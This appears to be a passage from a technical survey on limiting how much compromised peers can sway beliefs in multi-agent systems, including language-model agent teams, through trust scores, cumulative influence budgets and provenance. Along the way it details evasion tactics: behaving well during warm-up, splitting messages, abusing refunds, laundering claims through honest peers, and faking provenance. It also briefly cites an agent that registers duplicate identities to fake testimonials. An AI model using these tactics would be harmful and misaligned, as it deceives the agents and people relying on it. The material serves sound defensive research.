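Much of a peer's influence can come from its position in the network. When every agent gives equal weight to itself and each of its neighbours, an agent's centrality is proportional to the number of agents it listens to, including itself. In a star of 15 agents, the hub has 35% of the total centrality and each leaf has less than 5%.

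Ntemos and colleagues simulated 15 agents, four of them compromised. With observations that were right 80% of the time, a well-designed distortion misled both a randomly connected network and a star network with a compromised hub. At 95% accuracy, the random network reached the correct conclusion, but the star was still misled. The hub and three compromised leaves hold 49% of the centrality in such a star, compared with 27% for four agents in an evenly connected network. A budget that counted the same message equally from every peer would not reflect this difference.

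### Trust observations from outside the messages

The trust scores and centralities discussed so far depend on messages or connections. Robots that communicate by radio can also use the signal itself, which carries physical traces of where it came from. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each transmission comes with a noisy trust observation between 0 and 1, which tends to be above one half for a legitimate sender and below one half for a malicious one.

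The robots try to agree on a value by repeated averaging. Each robot sums how far a neighbour's observations lie above or below one half. It trusts the neighbour while the total is zero or more, and otherwise gives it no weight. Yemini and colleagues split each legitimate robot's value into the part that comes from legitimate starting values and the part that comes from malicious neighbours. Each round adds to the second part the weight the robot gives to malicious neighbours times the values they send, and later rounds of averaging carry these contributions forward.

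This sum can stay finite because, with probability 1, every robot eventually classifies all its neighbours correctly, after which nothing more is added. If a robot's observations of a malicious neighbour average one half minus c, the probability that it still trusts that neighbour after n observations is at most exp(−2nc²). The robots also reject any value above a known maximum, which limits how much each mistake can add.

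The mistakes are most frequent at the start, so Yemini and colleagues let the robots observe one another for a while before averaging. The table shows the effect for c = 0.1. The last column gives the sum of the bound over all later rounds.

| Observations before the first update | Chance of still trusting a malicious neighbour, at most | Expected later rounds of misplaced trust, at most |
|---|---|---|
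| 1 | 0.98 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 6.8 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

If the robot gives any one neighbour a weight of at most 0.1 and accepts values only up to 1, waiting for 200 observations limits that neighbour's direct influence on it to about 0.09 on average. Yemini and colleagues show that the deviation from the correct consensus shrinks exponentially as the wait gets longer. Classical results limit the number of malicious agents to half the number of separate routes that connect any two agents, but the robots can agree even when there are more.

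Waiting costs time, and all the robots have to start together. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) replace the wait with a form of stubbornness that fades:

next state = λ × initial state + (1 − λ) × average over itself and the neighbours it trusts

The anchor λ starts high and shrinks towards zero. Early on, when a robot is most likely to trust the wrong neighbour, the robot barely changes its value. Later it relies on its neighbours almost completely, which lets the group agree. A constant λ would prevent agreement. If λ shrinks slowly, the group ends closer to the value it would have reached without adversaries but takes longer to get there. The waiting period is the special case in which λ stays at 1 for a fixed time and then drops to 0.

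These guarantees depend on trust observations that an adversary cannot improve by behaving well. Yemini and colleagues assume that the average trust observation for a malicious agent never changes. The radio method that inspired their work detects Sybil identities because several false identities on one transmitter produce nearly the same signal. It would miss a genuine robot under an adversary's control, which would have its own signal. Teams of language-model agents seldom have comparable physical evidence and mostly judge peers by their messages. A compromised peer can therefore behave well throughout the waiting period, as the adaptive adversary did in the warm-up, and start pushing the other agents once the anchor has gone.

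### A guaranteed floor for small deviations

Other systems reassess their members for as long as they take part. *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) proposes such a scheme for vehicles that warn one another of accidents and road closures. When vehicles witness an event, they rate the vehicles that reported it. A central authority combines the ratings and excludes vehicles whose trust stays too low.

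Since a vehicle can also lie in its ratings, the authority gives each rater a credibility between 0 and 1. In every round it compares the rater's scores with the median score that other witnesses gave the same vehicles, and calculates the average deviation d. It then sets

new credibility = half the old credibility + half of max(0, 1 − d/tolerance)

Abasıkeleş-Turgut proves that if a rater starts with full credibility and never deviates by more than d, where d is below the tolerance, the rater's credibility never falls below 1 − d/tolerance. For a deviation of 0.1, this minimum is 0.67 with a tolerance of 0.3, and 0.8 with IPEK's own tolerance of 0.5. A rater who deviates by the full tolerance or more loses half their remaining credibility each round.

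The proposition protects honest witnesses who make small errors. It protects a compromised rater equally well, because the formula uses the size of the deviation but not its direction. A rater who scores the same vehicle 0.1 too high in every round keeps the same floor, even after a thousand rounds, as one who makes equally large errors in both directions, although the first rater's errors add up while the second's mostly cancel.

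In simulations with about a quarter of the vehicles compromised, milder manipulation partly escaped the test. Attackers that rated honest vehicles 0.2 and accomplices 0.9 had an average credibility of 0.53, compared with 0.42 for attackers that used 0.1 and 1.0. Honest vehicles averaged 0.75. The milder ratings also did less damage, and at every strength of manipulation IPEK gave a random attacker a lower trust score than a random honest vehicle at least 87% of the time. But each simulation lasted 1,000 seconds and the authority updated its scores every 50 seconds, so an attacker had only about 20 rounds to accumulate an effect. Even the attackers using the mildest ratings, 0.4 for honest vehicles and 0.7 for accomplices, were trying to change who was trusted within that time.

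### Building up trust and spending it

IPEK mainly targets a vehicle that reports potholes correctly to build up trust and then lies about an accident. A correct report closes a fraction of the gap between the vehicle's trust and 1, and a false report removes a fraction of the trust it has. These fractions are 3% and 5.4% for the least important events, and 13.5% and 66.8% for the most important ones.

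A vehicle with a trust of 0.8 that lies once about a critical event drops to 0.27. To get back to 0.8, it needs 43 correct reports about trivial events or nine about critical ones. This penalty discourages such lies but doesn't limit their number. By repeating the cycle, a vehicle could tell a hundred of them over several thousand reports.

False reports about trivial events lower a vehicle's trust much less than false reports about critical ones. If a vehicle's reports are false one time in five, its trust drifts towards about 0.69 when the events are trivial and 0.45 when they are critical. The trust of an honest vehicle that misjudges one trivial event in 20 drifts towards 0.91. The penalty for trivial events is deliberately light, because disagreements over them are often honest mistakes of little consequence. This suits road traffic better than a team of agents, in which many unimportant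 messages can together support an important conclusion.

IPEK performed worst against attackers that alternated between honesty and lying on a fixed schedule. When these attackers made up 25% of the vehicles and also falsified their ratings, the scheme excluded 89% of them, after an average of 445 seconds, and wrongly excluded 15.5% of the honest vehicles. When they made up 30%, it excluded only 55% of them and about half of the honest vehicles.

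TrustGuard, an earlier framework for peer-to-peer networks that Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu published in 2005, addresses peers whose behaviour changes. It scores a peer on its current behaviour, its average behaviour over time and the direction of change, so a sudden turn for the worse lowers the peer's score straight away, even after a long good record. A peer that has pushed gently in the same direction since its first message avoids this penalty because its behaviour never suddenly worsens.

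## Keeping a running account of each peer's influence

A peer that always pushes gently in the same direction may never break a per-update limit or lose its good standing, but the sum of its pushes keeps growing. A *cumulative budget* limits the total *influence* one peer or source may have on an agent over a stated period, where influence is the part of a change in the agent's state due to that peer. The agent keeps an account for each peer, deducts from it whenever a message from that peer changes the agent's state, and accepts no further changes from the peer once the account is empty.

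### From a message to a charge

Every account opens with the budget B, and R is what the peer has left. When a message arrives, the agent or the software around it

1. applies the per-update limit, as before;
2. decides whose account to charge, usually the sender's;
3. estimates c, the influence the message would have if the agent accepted it;
4. compares c with R;
5. accepts the message in full if c ≤ R, and otherwise either shrinks the change to size R or refuses the message;
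6. subtracts the charge from R and records it next to the change it paid for.

The per-update limit stays in place because the peer could otherwise spend its whole budget in one message.

Step 5 is easy when the state is a number, because software can move a number part of the way. Software can't apply 40% of a message's influence to a language model, or remove that influence once the model has read the message. It can instead try the message on a copy of the agent and discard the copy if the change is too large for the budget. The software can shrink the change only if it stores the belief as a number outside the model.

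Accounts can also fail when an agent handles several messages at once, because two messages from one peer may both be checked against the same balance and pass step 4. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, deals with this problem for budgets of model calls, tokens and bytes. Before a step starts, it reserves the most that step could use. Afterwards it charges the actual amount, or the full reservation if it has no better measurement. An influence account could work the same way, with the per-update limit as the reservation.

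### Twelve small messages

Suppose an agent puts the odds against a claim at 99 to 1, which is −4.60 in log-odds. A compromised peer sends messages supporting the claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning the agent considers the message 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each message adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to the log-odds, which is within a per-update limit of 0.5.

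| Messages accepted | Log-odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1% |
| 4 | −2.97 | 5% |
| 8 | −1.35 | 21% |
| 11 | −0.13 | 47% |
| 12 | 0.27 | 57% |

The first four messages use 1.62 of the peer's budget of 2 for this claim. The software reduces the fifth message's influence from 0.405 to 0.378 and rejects the rest, so the claim's probability stops at 7%. A second compromised peer with its own budget of 2 would raise it to 36%, and a third to 80%.

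If the twelve messages had reported twelve independent observations, the agent would have been right to end at 57%. One peer's reports, however, share whatever is wrong with that peer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, give a formula for this case. The agent does not know exactly how reliable a source is and has only its record of right and wrong reports. With a = right + 1 and b = wrong + 1, n reports that all support a claim multiply its odds by

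(a/b) × (a + 1)/(b + 1) × … × (a + n − 1)/(b + n − 1)

For a source that has been right five times and wrong three times, the first report multiplies the odds by 1.5, as in the example. Twelve reports multiply them by 13.6 rather than 130, so the claim's probability ends at 12% instead of 57%. Later reports count for less because an unreliable source could easily be wrong in all of them. Forty such reports still bring the claim to exactly even odds, so the agent needs a cap even when it weighs the evidence properly.

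### What the budgets guarantee

Suppose f of an agent's peers are compromised and each has a budget B. Then

displacement ≤ sum of their influences ≤ sum of their charges ≤ fB

The first inequality holds if the messages together move the agent no further than the sum of their separate effects. The second holds if the charges are never too small. The third is the budget rule. In the example, the claim is 4.60 away from even odds, so a budget of 2 per peer protects the agent against two compromised peers but not against three.

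Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) show in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the joint effect of several compromised agents can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The paper's upper bound on the harm grows with the square of the number of compromised agents.

A budget that never refills eventually silences every honest peer that has enough to say. A designer can therefore give back an amount r per round, the *refill rate*, without letting the balance exceed B. In any T rounds, a peer starts with at most B, gets back at most rT and cannot overdraw, so its influence is at most

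B + rT

With B = 2 and r = 0.05, a single peer can pass 4.60 after 52 rounds, and two colluding peers can pass it after six. Halving the refill rate only doubles these times. *PerMIT* (2026), a scheme for securing agents' memory, has the same limitation. It proves a budget bound for each period but, without a further condition, not for the sum over unlimited periods.

One such condition is that the refills have a finite sum. If the first refill is r and each later one is half the one before, they add up to less than 2r. This is hardly different from a slightly larger budget with no refills, so honest peers would again run out.

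A better option may be to let the influence fade as the budget refills. If the agent's belief returns towards its own evidence by a fraction λ of the displacement each round, one peer can never displace the belief by more than B + r/λ. With B = 2 and both r and λ at 0.05, the limit is 3, which keeps the agent's probability for the claim below 17% however long the peer continues. However, the agent also gradually forgets what honest peers have taught it, unless they send new evidence or the agent adds what it learned to its own evidence.

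### Three units of account

Accurate charges require a way to measure influence. The main options differ widely in cost.

| Unit | Measurement | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | Compare the state before and after the message | One comparison of vectors | Small changes in wording that reverse a decision |
| Log-odds of a claim | Compare the claim's probability before and after | A short query for each claim | Claims that nobody listed |
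| Difference with and without the message | Run the agent both ways | Several extra runs per message | Support for an answer the agent would have given anyway |

Distance is a suitable measure of influence for agents whose beliefs are numbers. Abedini and colleagues fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen equation to groups of agents. In that equation, a peer's contribution to a change in belief is its weight per round times the gap between its belief and the receiver's. The agent that started at 0.1 and heard only a neighbour reporting 1 gave that neighbour a weight of 0.40, so the first charge is 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36. After the agent's belief settles at 0.70, the neighbour is still charged 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12 a round, so its budget keeps shrinking even though the belief no longer changes. Once the budget runs out, the agent ignores the neighbour and returns to 0.1.

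For text, cosine distance is a poor unit of influence because many small changes in one direction produce a total distance far larger than the sum of their individual distances. Measuring the angle instead solves this problem, since the sum of the individual angles is never less than the angle of the total change.

Distances between texts, however, do not measure how a message affects a decision. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of one language model debate, and repeated this with three different models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. They measured how strongly an agent favoured a peer's answer over its own previous answer as the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, which is on the same scale as log-odds. Describing a peer as having a strong rather than a poor track record raised this difference by 0.56 to 1.91, even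 though the peer's argument was unchanged.

Measuring influence as a change in log-odds comes closer to measuring its effect on the decision. Some agents already store their beliefs as log-odds, outside the language model. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes players that guess one another's hidden roles. After each event, the software calculates how much to change a belief from the event's basic weight, its direction and the credibility of its source. The software could add exactly that amount to the source's running total, but the total would not include any effect that the text has on the language model directly.

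Without such a store, the software has to query the model. The method that needs the least compute is to ask for an answer as soon as the agent has read a message, before it reasons about it. This would catch many changes but not all. When agents in the debates changed their answer, the new answer was already readable at that point in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Another possible shortcut is to estimate influence from the model's attention, the mechanism that links each word to earlier ones. But in Qwen3.5-9B, blocking all the attention links to the peers' messages removed only 80% of their effect, because this model also carries information forward by another route.

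The third unit measures cause and effect most directly. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) starts with a model's answer when all the information is present, then removes one piece at a time and samples four new answers after each removal. An agent would need 41 answers to assess ten messages. By this definition, a piece that supports the model's answer has no influence if the model would have given the same answer without it.

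Gradual manipulation makes that definition misleading. Suppose the agent in the example answers yes whenever the log-odds are above zero. If the software measures each message's influence as it arrives, the first eleven have none and the twelfth has all the influence. If the software instead waits for the twelfth and then removes each message in turn, every removal changes the answer, so all twelve count as decisive. After a thirteenth message, removing any single one no longer changes the answer, so all thirteen count as having no influence.

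The problem is the yes-or-no answer, not the comparison with and without a message. Each removal changes the log-odds by 0.405 in all three cases. An agent that can do the extra runs should therefore compare log-odds with and without the message, as Batra and colleagues did. *DriftGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to memory by estimating, while the agent is running, how much each retrieved entry contributes to drift.

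A designer could simply ask a language model which peer caused a change in an agent's beliefs. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tested a related task, in which agents tried to identify which part of their own system had caused a failure. When each agent assessed the evidence separately and then voted in private, the group did better than a single outside model in all nine test configurations, by up to 50 percentage points. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to blame the same part, often the wrong one. The paper tested blame for failures rather than influence on beliefs, but a compromised peer that helped decide how much influence to attribute to each agent would have an obvious reason to attribute its own influence to others.

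### Net and absolute charges

An absolute account of a peer's influence adds up the size of every change the peer causes, whatever its direction, while a net account lets opposite changes cancel. If a peer raises a belief by 0.4 and later lowers it by 0.4, the absolute account records 0.8 and the net account records 0.

Net charging uses less of an honest peer's budget, because random errors mostly cancel. In an absolute account, 100 random errors of 0.01 use 1.0 of the budget, the same as 100 pushes of that size in one direction. With net charging, a peer that corrects its own mistake also recovers the budget the mistake used.

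A peer can abuse these refunds. Suppose a peer with a budget of 2 lowers a belief by 2, and the agent's own evidence then brings the belief back to where it was. The peer's net account is still −2, so it can raise the belief by 4 before the account reaches +2. The peer can also raise the belief just before each decision and lower it afterwards, as often as it likes.

Any account that accepts negative entries needs this kind of scrutiny, even when it counts something simpler. *Concordat* (2026) budgets tokens, tool calls and dollars for language-model agents. When one agent hands work to another, the software deducts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's, so agents can't spend the same allowance twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by handing work on. The next version fixed this.

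A compromise is to keep two accounts for each peer and claim, one for upward changes and one for downward changes, with no refunds. Neither trick can then move the belief more than B beyond its proper value in either direction. The honest peer's random errors use up about half of each account, so its accounts last twice as long as those of an adversary that sends the same number of messages but pushes only one way.

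### When messages work together

Suppose one peer tells an agent that readings above 40 mean a valve has failed, and a second peer reports a reading of 43. Neither message alone changes the agent's view of the valve, but together they do. If the software attributes to each message the change it makes on arrival, it records all the influence under whichever peer's message arrives second, so the same two messages can produce different accounts depending on their order.

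A well-known solution is to average over all possible orders, as Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition. Each peer would then be charged half. An exact calculation requires running the agent on every subset of the messages, which is 1,024 runs for ten messages. Charging both peers the full amount takes less computation and keeps the total within fB, because no compromised peer is charged too little. But honest peers would use up their budgets faster whenever they contributed to a joint conclusion, even a correct one.

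Even the parts of a single message can interact. Batra and colleagues showed agents only the answer from a peer's message, then only its reasoning, then both. In Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone shifted the preference by 0.59 and the reasoning alone by 1.31, and their sum roughly equalled the effect of the whole message. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sum fell 0.69 short of the whole, and in Gemma-4-E4B it exceeded the whole by 0.43. With a model like Llama, a peer could have less influence counted against its budget by splitting a message into parts that the software measures separately. *DriftGuard* cites an attack on agent memory that similarly combines individually harmless fragments.

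### Claims that come back through others

Suppose the compromised peer sends its claim to the agent it wants to influence and also to two honest peers, who pass it on to that agent in their own words. The receiver charges the honest peers' messages to their own accounts, so the claim can draw on three accounts of 2 instead of one. This can raise the probability the receiver gives the claim to 80%, although the bound for a single compromised peer was 7%. Engineers who combine readings from several sensors call this kind of double counting "data incest", and economists who study the same mistake in people call it "persuasion bias".

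Discussion makes such overlap normal. Batra and colleagues measured it among three agents, on questions where the agents had at first disagreed. After twelve rounds of debate, the three were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, because they were nearly always right or wrong together. When they reconsidered their answers without seeing one another's, they were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

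The remedy is to count a claim's influence against the budget of its original source, using the claim's *provenance*, a record of which source it came from and through whom. If the receiver has already counted the underlying observation, a repetition should have no further influence and leave every budget unchanged. If the observation is new to the receiver, it counts against the original source's budget, even when another peer delivered the message. Any observation that peer adds counts against its own budget.

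Huang and colleagues tested whether language models can follow the first of these rules. Their prompts stated which reports repeated an earlier observation. After eight repetitions, the log-odds of two small models fine-tuned on the correct probabilities for individual cases still shifted by 1.01 and 1.11, about half of a budget of 2. Extra training on pairs of cases, which taught the models to ignore repetitions and respond to new evidence, cut the shifts to 0.09 and 0.12.

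The models did not achieve this by ignoring everything. In cases that differed only in whether a report was a copy or a new observation, the researchers compared the difference in the models' responses with the correct difference. The fitted slope, which would ideally be 1, rose from 0.03 to 0.78 in one model and from 0.07 to 0.77 in the other. A correct provenance record is therefore of limited use if the language model still responds to repetitions. Software that filters out repetitions before the model sees them would be a more direct safeguard. These tests used artificial yes-or-no questions and records that were always correct.

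The Mesh Memory Protocol keeps part of the record that such an account needs. Each message that Xu's agents store lists its parents (the messages it came from directly) and all its earlier ancestors. When a message arrives, the receiver checks whether any ancestor is one of its own, to detect when its own claim has come back. The same list could show which peers' accounts the message's influence should count against. The list can be wrong even without an adversary. A sample record that Xu published lists the message as its own parent because of a software fault that later versions fixed.

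In a long conversation, nearly every message eventually descends from nearly every peer. Counting each message in full against all of those peers would exhaust everyone's budget. Dividing it among them would count only a small fraction of a claim against the compromised peer that started it. The account therefore has to track individual observations, which is harder than tracking messages when agents summarise and rephrase.

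An adversary can also falsify provenance. If a compromised peer presents another peer's claim as its own, the charge counts against its own budget and the bound still holds. If it falsely names an honest peer as the origin, the charge counts against that peer's budget instead. The receiver should therefore charge the named origin only if it can verify the name, for example with a cryptographic signature, and otherwise charge the sender. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, likewise concludes that trusted intermediaries can launder a claim unless the system tracks its source through them, though his own system does not yet do this.

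A peer can also gain influence through the agent's own memory. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two texts, so that a peer's response appeared to be the agent's own earlier opinion. The swap moved the agent towards that text by 0.75 to 1.30, depending on the model. A claim stored in memory as the agent's own note could therefore gain influence long after it was counted against the peer's budget, unless the note names its source.

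### The comparison with privacy budgets

The best-developed theory of cumulative budgets concerns privacy. An organisation that answers questions about a confidential database can add random noise to each answer, so that it depends very little on any one person's data. In differential privacy, the number ε limits how much an answer may reveal about one person. Many answers together reveal more, and the simplest way to limit the total is to add up their values of ε.

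*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens when an analyst chooses each question, and how much privacy loss to allow for it, after seeing the earlier answers. It defines a privacy filter, which stops the analyst before the total privacy loss exceeds a preset budget, and a privacy odometer, which has no preset budget and reports an upper limit on the loss so far. The influence account needs both functions, because it must refuse messages when the budget runs out and record how much each peer has used.

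Adding up the ε values remains valid for both tools, even when the analyst adapts. If the values are fixed in advance, a tighter rule limits the total loss from 10,000 answers at 0.01 each to about 6.3, except with a probability of one in a million, whereas addition gives a limit of 100. Rogers and colleagues show that an analyst who chooses the values along the way can't simply apply this tighter rule. They construct a filter that is nearly as good, but prove that an odometer must sometimes be slightly worse. Work such as *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) still investigates how much is lost by allowing adaptive choices.

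An influence account should use plain addition, because a compromised peer can make all its pushes point the same way. The tighter privacy rule relies on losses partly cancelling, which happens because the organisation adds fresh noise to each answer. Controlling the noise also lets the organisation calculate the largest possible loss from an answer before giving it. An agent has to estimate what a message did to a language model, with no comparable guarantee for that estimate.

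### Budgets in today's agent software

As of October 2026, four searches of the preprint server arXiv had found no published system that gives each peer in a language-model team a cumulative influence budget. The searches did not cover the wider web, so commercial or unpublished systems may exist. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) studies influence budgets, but they limit what a campaign may spend on sending messages, not what a receiver lets one peer change.

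Several systems have parts of the mechanism. *Agent libOS* and *Concordat* keep running accounts of computing resources, Xu's protocol records the ancestry of messages, and the agents in the deduction games calculate a separate change in log-odds for each event. Singh limits the reliability of each stored observation according to its source. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agent frameworks generally lack an explicit record of what changed a belief and whether the source was reliable. An agent needs that record to count a change in belief against a peer's influence budget.

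## How large a budget to allow, and to whom

A budget has to be small enough that the compromised peers can't jointly overturn a correct belief, but large enough that honest peers can correct a wrong one. A designer can work out the upper limit from the strength of the evidence behind the correct belief.

### Dividing the margin

Take again the agent that puts the odds against a claim at 99 to 1, or −4.60 in log-odds. Suppose it acts on the claim once the log-odds rise above zero. If f peers are compromised and each has a budget B that never refills, the agent is safe as long as

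f × B < 4.60

With three compromised peers, each may have at most about 1.5.

| Compromised peers assumed | Budget per peer must stay below | Most that one peer can multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | 99 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.6 |

The limit also applies to honest peers. If the claim is true, three honest peers with budgets of 1.5 each can't convince the agent of it either. Four can if nobody opposes them, but if three compromised peers use their own budgets to defend the false belief, it takes seven.

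The margin also depends on the belief and on how the agent acts on it. An agent that takes precautions once a claim reaches 10% has a margin of only 2.40, which leaves 0.80 for each of three peers. If the agent's evidence makes the claim 70% likely to be false, and it acts once the claim reaches even odds, each peer's budget is 0.28. A single budget for all claims is therefore too large for some beliefs and too small for others.

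The number of compromised peers is harder to estimate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that classical fault-tolerance theory assumes a fixed, known number, whereas in a working system the share can change as a compromise spreads from agent to agent. Underestimating the number by even one can have a large effect. With budgets of 1.5, three compromised peers bring the claim to 48%, and a fourth brings it to 80%.

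A designer who can't estimate f could cap the combined influence of all peers. A common cap of 4.5 protects the belief from any number of compromised peers, but one of them could use up the whole cap before any other peer has had any influence.

### Budgets that peers earn

A fixed budget allows a peer that has been right for months no more influence than one that arrived this morning. In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) proposed a rule that lets a peer's influence grow with its track record. They designed it for recommender systems, which predict what a person will like from other people's ratings. They summarised it the next year in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008).

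The system processes ratings one at a time, and each rating changes its prediction of, for example, whether a particular viewer will like a film. Once that viewer has rated the film, the system can calculate whether each earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. It then limits each rater's influence so that their next rating can do no more harm than the good they have done so far plus a small starting allowance, c/n. The designer chooses n, the number of false identities to withstand, and c, the total damage to tolerate from all of them.

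In symbols, let p be the prediction before a rating arrives and q the prediction if the rating had full weight, both between 0 and 1. The error is the squared difference from the truth, so it also lies between 0 and 1. A rater's reputation R starts at c/n, and the system

1. sets the rater's weight w to R, or to 1 if R is larger than 1;
2. changes the prediction to (1 − w)p + wq;
3. waits for the truth, then adds w × (error of p − error of q) to R.

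A rater whose rating increases the error by the maximum possible amount loses w of reputation. Since w is never more than the rater's reputation R, the reputation can't fall below zero. The damage is also never greater than the reputation lost, because the squared error of a weighted average of two predictions is at most the same weighted average of their squared errors. Over any number of ratings, one identity can therefore do net damage of at most c/n, and n identities can do at most c.

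Suppose c is 1, which corresponds to getting one film completely wrong, and n is 100. An honest newcomer starts with a weight of 0.01. It rates films for which the prediction would otherwise be 0.5, moves q to 0.9 each time, and is always right. Each film then multiplies its reputation by 1.24, so the newcomer reaches full weight after 22 films. Over those films, it reduces the total error by about 1.5, compared with 5.3 if it had had full weight from the start.

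Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most with the logarithm of n/c. In the example, increasing the number of identities the system can withstand from 100 to 10,000 lengthens the newcomer's wait from 22 films to 43. For a newcomer that is right nine times in ten, the wait grows from about 41 films to about 83.

They also prove that no other method can do fundamentally better. Until a rater has a long record, the system can't reliably distinguish a well-informed rater from one guessing at random, so any limit that holds back the guesser must also hold back the well-informed rater.

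### A thousand identities

Sybil identities are the best argument for earned budgets. If an adversary joins a team under 1,000 names and each name gets a budget of 1.5, its total budget is 1,500. Dividing the margin of 4.60 equally among the names would leave each with 0.0046, and an honest peer with that budget could change the odds by less than half a percent. Under the Influence Limiter, each name starts with a reputation of 0.001, so all 1,000 together can do no more damage than one completely wrong prediction. An honest newcomer that is always right reaches full weight after 33 films.

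The guarantee holds only for the number of identities the designer planned for. If the adversary uses 10,000 identities, each starting at 0.001, the damage limit rises to 10. Resnick and Sami show that a system able to withstand an unlimited number of identities would have to ignore honest raters entirely, which would make it useless.

Software agents can easily acquire new identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers itself several times and has three of its identities report good experiences with a fourth. Such testimonials are worthless under the Influence Limiter, which scores a rating only by its effect on the prediction. Repeating a well-established rater's latest rating also earns almost nothing, since the prediction already reflects it.

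Charging for each identity helps limit an adversary's total influence if the charge recurs. In the model of *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), an adversary's influence is the sum over all its identities, and the adversary can sometimes reuse the same resource from one period to the next. If the charge were a single deposit, the adversary could then use that deposit to get a new budget at every refill.

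### When the truth comes late or never

The Influence Limiter depends on eventually checking many of the claims it handles against the truth. For a film recommendation, the check is the viewer's own rating. In a team of agents, a test run may show whether a code change works, but the team may never find out whether a plan was the best available or why a customer left.

Delays in settling claims could let a peer do more damage than its reputation should allow. A peer with a reputation of 0.5 that makes ten claims before the first is settled could do up to 5 units of damage, because nothing has been deducted yet. To prevent this, the software would have to reserve part of the peer's reputation for each open claim.

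The feedback also has to come from a source the peer can't influence. An agent that judges old claims by its current beliefs will reward whoever shaped those beliefs. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) has a version of this problem in its protocol for knowledge bases that many agents maintain. The protocol raises an agent's reputation when its vote agrees with the final decision, so on a topic with few voters, a small coordinated group could decide the outcome and gain reputation for having voted for it.

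Resnick and Sami's rule has two more gaps that matter for gradual manipulation. It counts only the immediate effect of a rating, so a sender loses no extra reputation for a message that leads the agent to misread later, honest messages. It also weighs all errors equally, so a peer can build up a reputation on trivial claims and use it on an important one. A designer could fix the second gap by giving each claim a stake s, counting its errors s times and capping the peer's weight at R/s, where R is the peer's reputation. A peer with a reputation of 1 would then have full weight on an ordinary claim and a weight of 1% on one that matters a hundred times as much.

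### A cheap push in a learning game

The budgets discussed so far are limits that a defender sets. In research on games, "budget" can also mean the amount of manipulation an attack requires, so a smaller budget means an easier attack. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, calculate how much an adversary must distort the payoffs that one agent observes in order to mislead a whole group.

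Yao and colleagues study games in which each agent repeatedly picks an action and sees only its own payoff, which depends on everyone's actions. For example, firms that sell the same product each choose how much to produce. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no agent could gain by changing only its own. These games are *strongly monotone*, which means that the agents' incentives pull them back towards a single equilibrium, more strongly the further they stray. Several known learning methods are guaranteed to reach that equilibrium.

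The adversary makes one agent's best action appear a fixed distance from the true one. It chooses false payoffs that match the true ones at the wrong action, so it has to alter less as the agent gets closer to that action. The other agents receive true payoffs but adapt to the misled agent, so the group settles somewhere other than where it would have without the adversary.

Let α be the learning speed, so that the distance to the equilibrium after t rounds shrinks in proportion to t^−α. Yao and colleagues prove that the total distortion needed over T rounds grows no faster than T^(1 − 2α/3). At α = 0.25, the fastest speed possible in this setting, ten times as many rounds require less than seven times the distortion, and the average distortion per round shrinks towards zero.

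The attack requires more total distortion when the group learns more slowly. For one leading algorithm, Yao and colleagues prove that the group still finds the true equilibrium if the total distortion grows more slowly than T^(1 − α).

| Learning speed α | The algorithm withstands totals growing more slowly than | The attack succeeds with totals growing like |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | T^0.75 | T^0.83 |
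| 0.15 | T^0.85 | T^0.90 |
| 0.05 | T^0.95 | T^0.97 |

The cases between the two columns remain an open question. In simulations with 10, 50 and 100 firms, the attacked group always settled away from the equilibrium, but larger groups settled closer to it. The attack also needed the smallest budget against the fastest learners.

A budget with a constant refill rate r gives a peer rT over T rounds, which eventually exceeds every total in the table, though this can take a long time. If the attack required a total of exactly T^(5/6), a refill of 0.5 per round would be enough after 64 rounds, but a refill of 0.05 only after 64 million.

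The result also suggests a compromise between a constant refill and one that nearly stops. If the refill in round t is r/√t, the total grows like √T, more slowly than anything in the table. With r = 0.05, a peer gets back about 10 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 500 under a constant refill. Refills for honest peers would shrink too, which may be acceptable in a stable task where they have less to report over time. The result applies to language-model agents only by analogy, because their tasks change and their beliefs are not payoffs in a fixed game.

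### Limiting the speed of damage

If budgets have to refill, the defender can at least keep the damage slow enough for someone to notice. LOCKSS, short for Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe, is built on that idea. Libraries use it to preserve electronic journals. Each library keeps its own copy and occasionally compares it with other libraries' copies. Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003) designed and simulated a new voting protocol for LOCKSS in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*.

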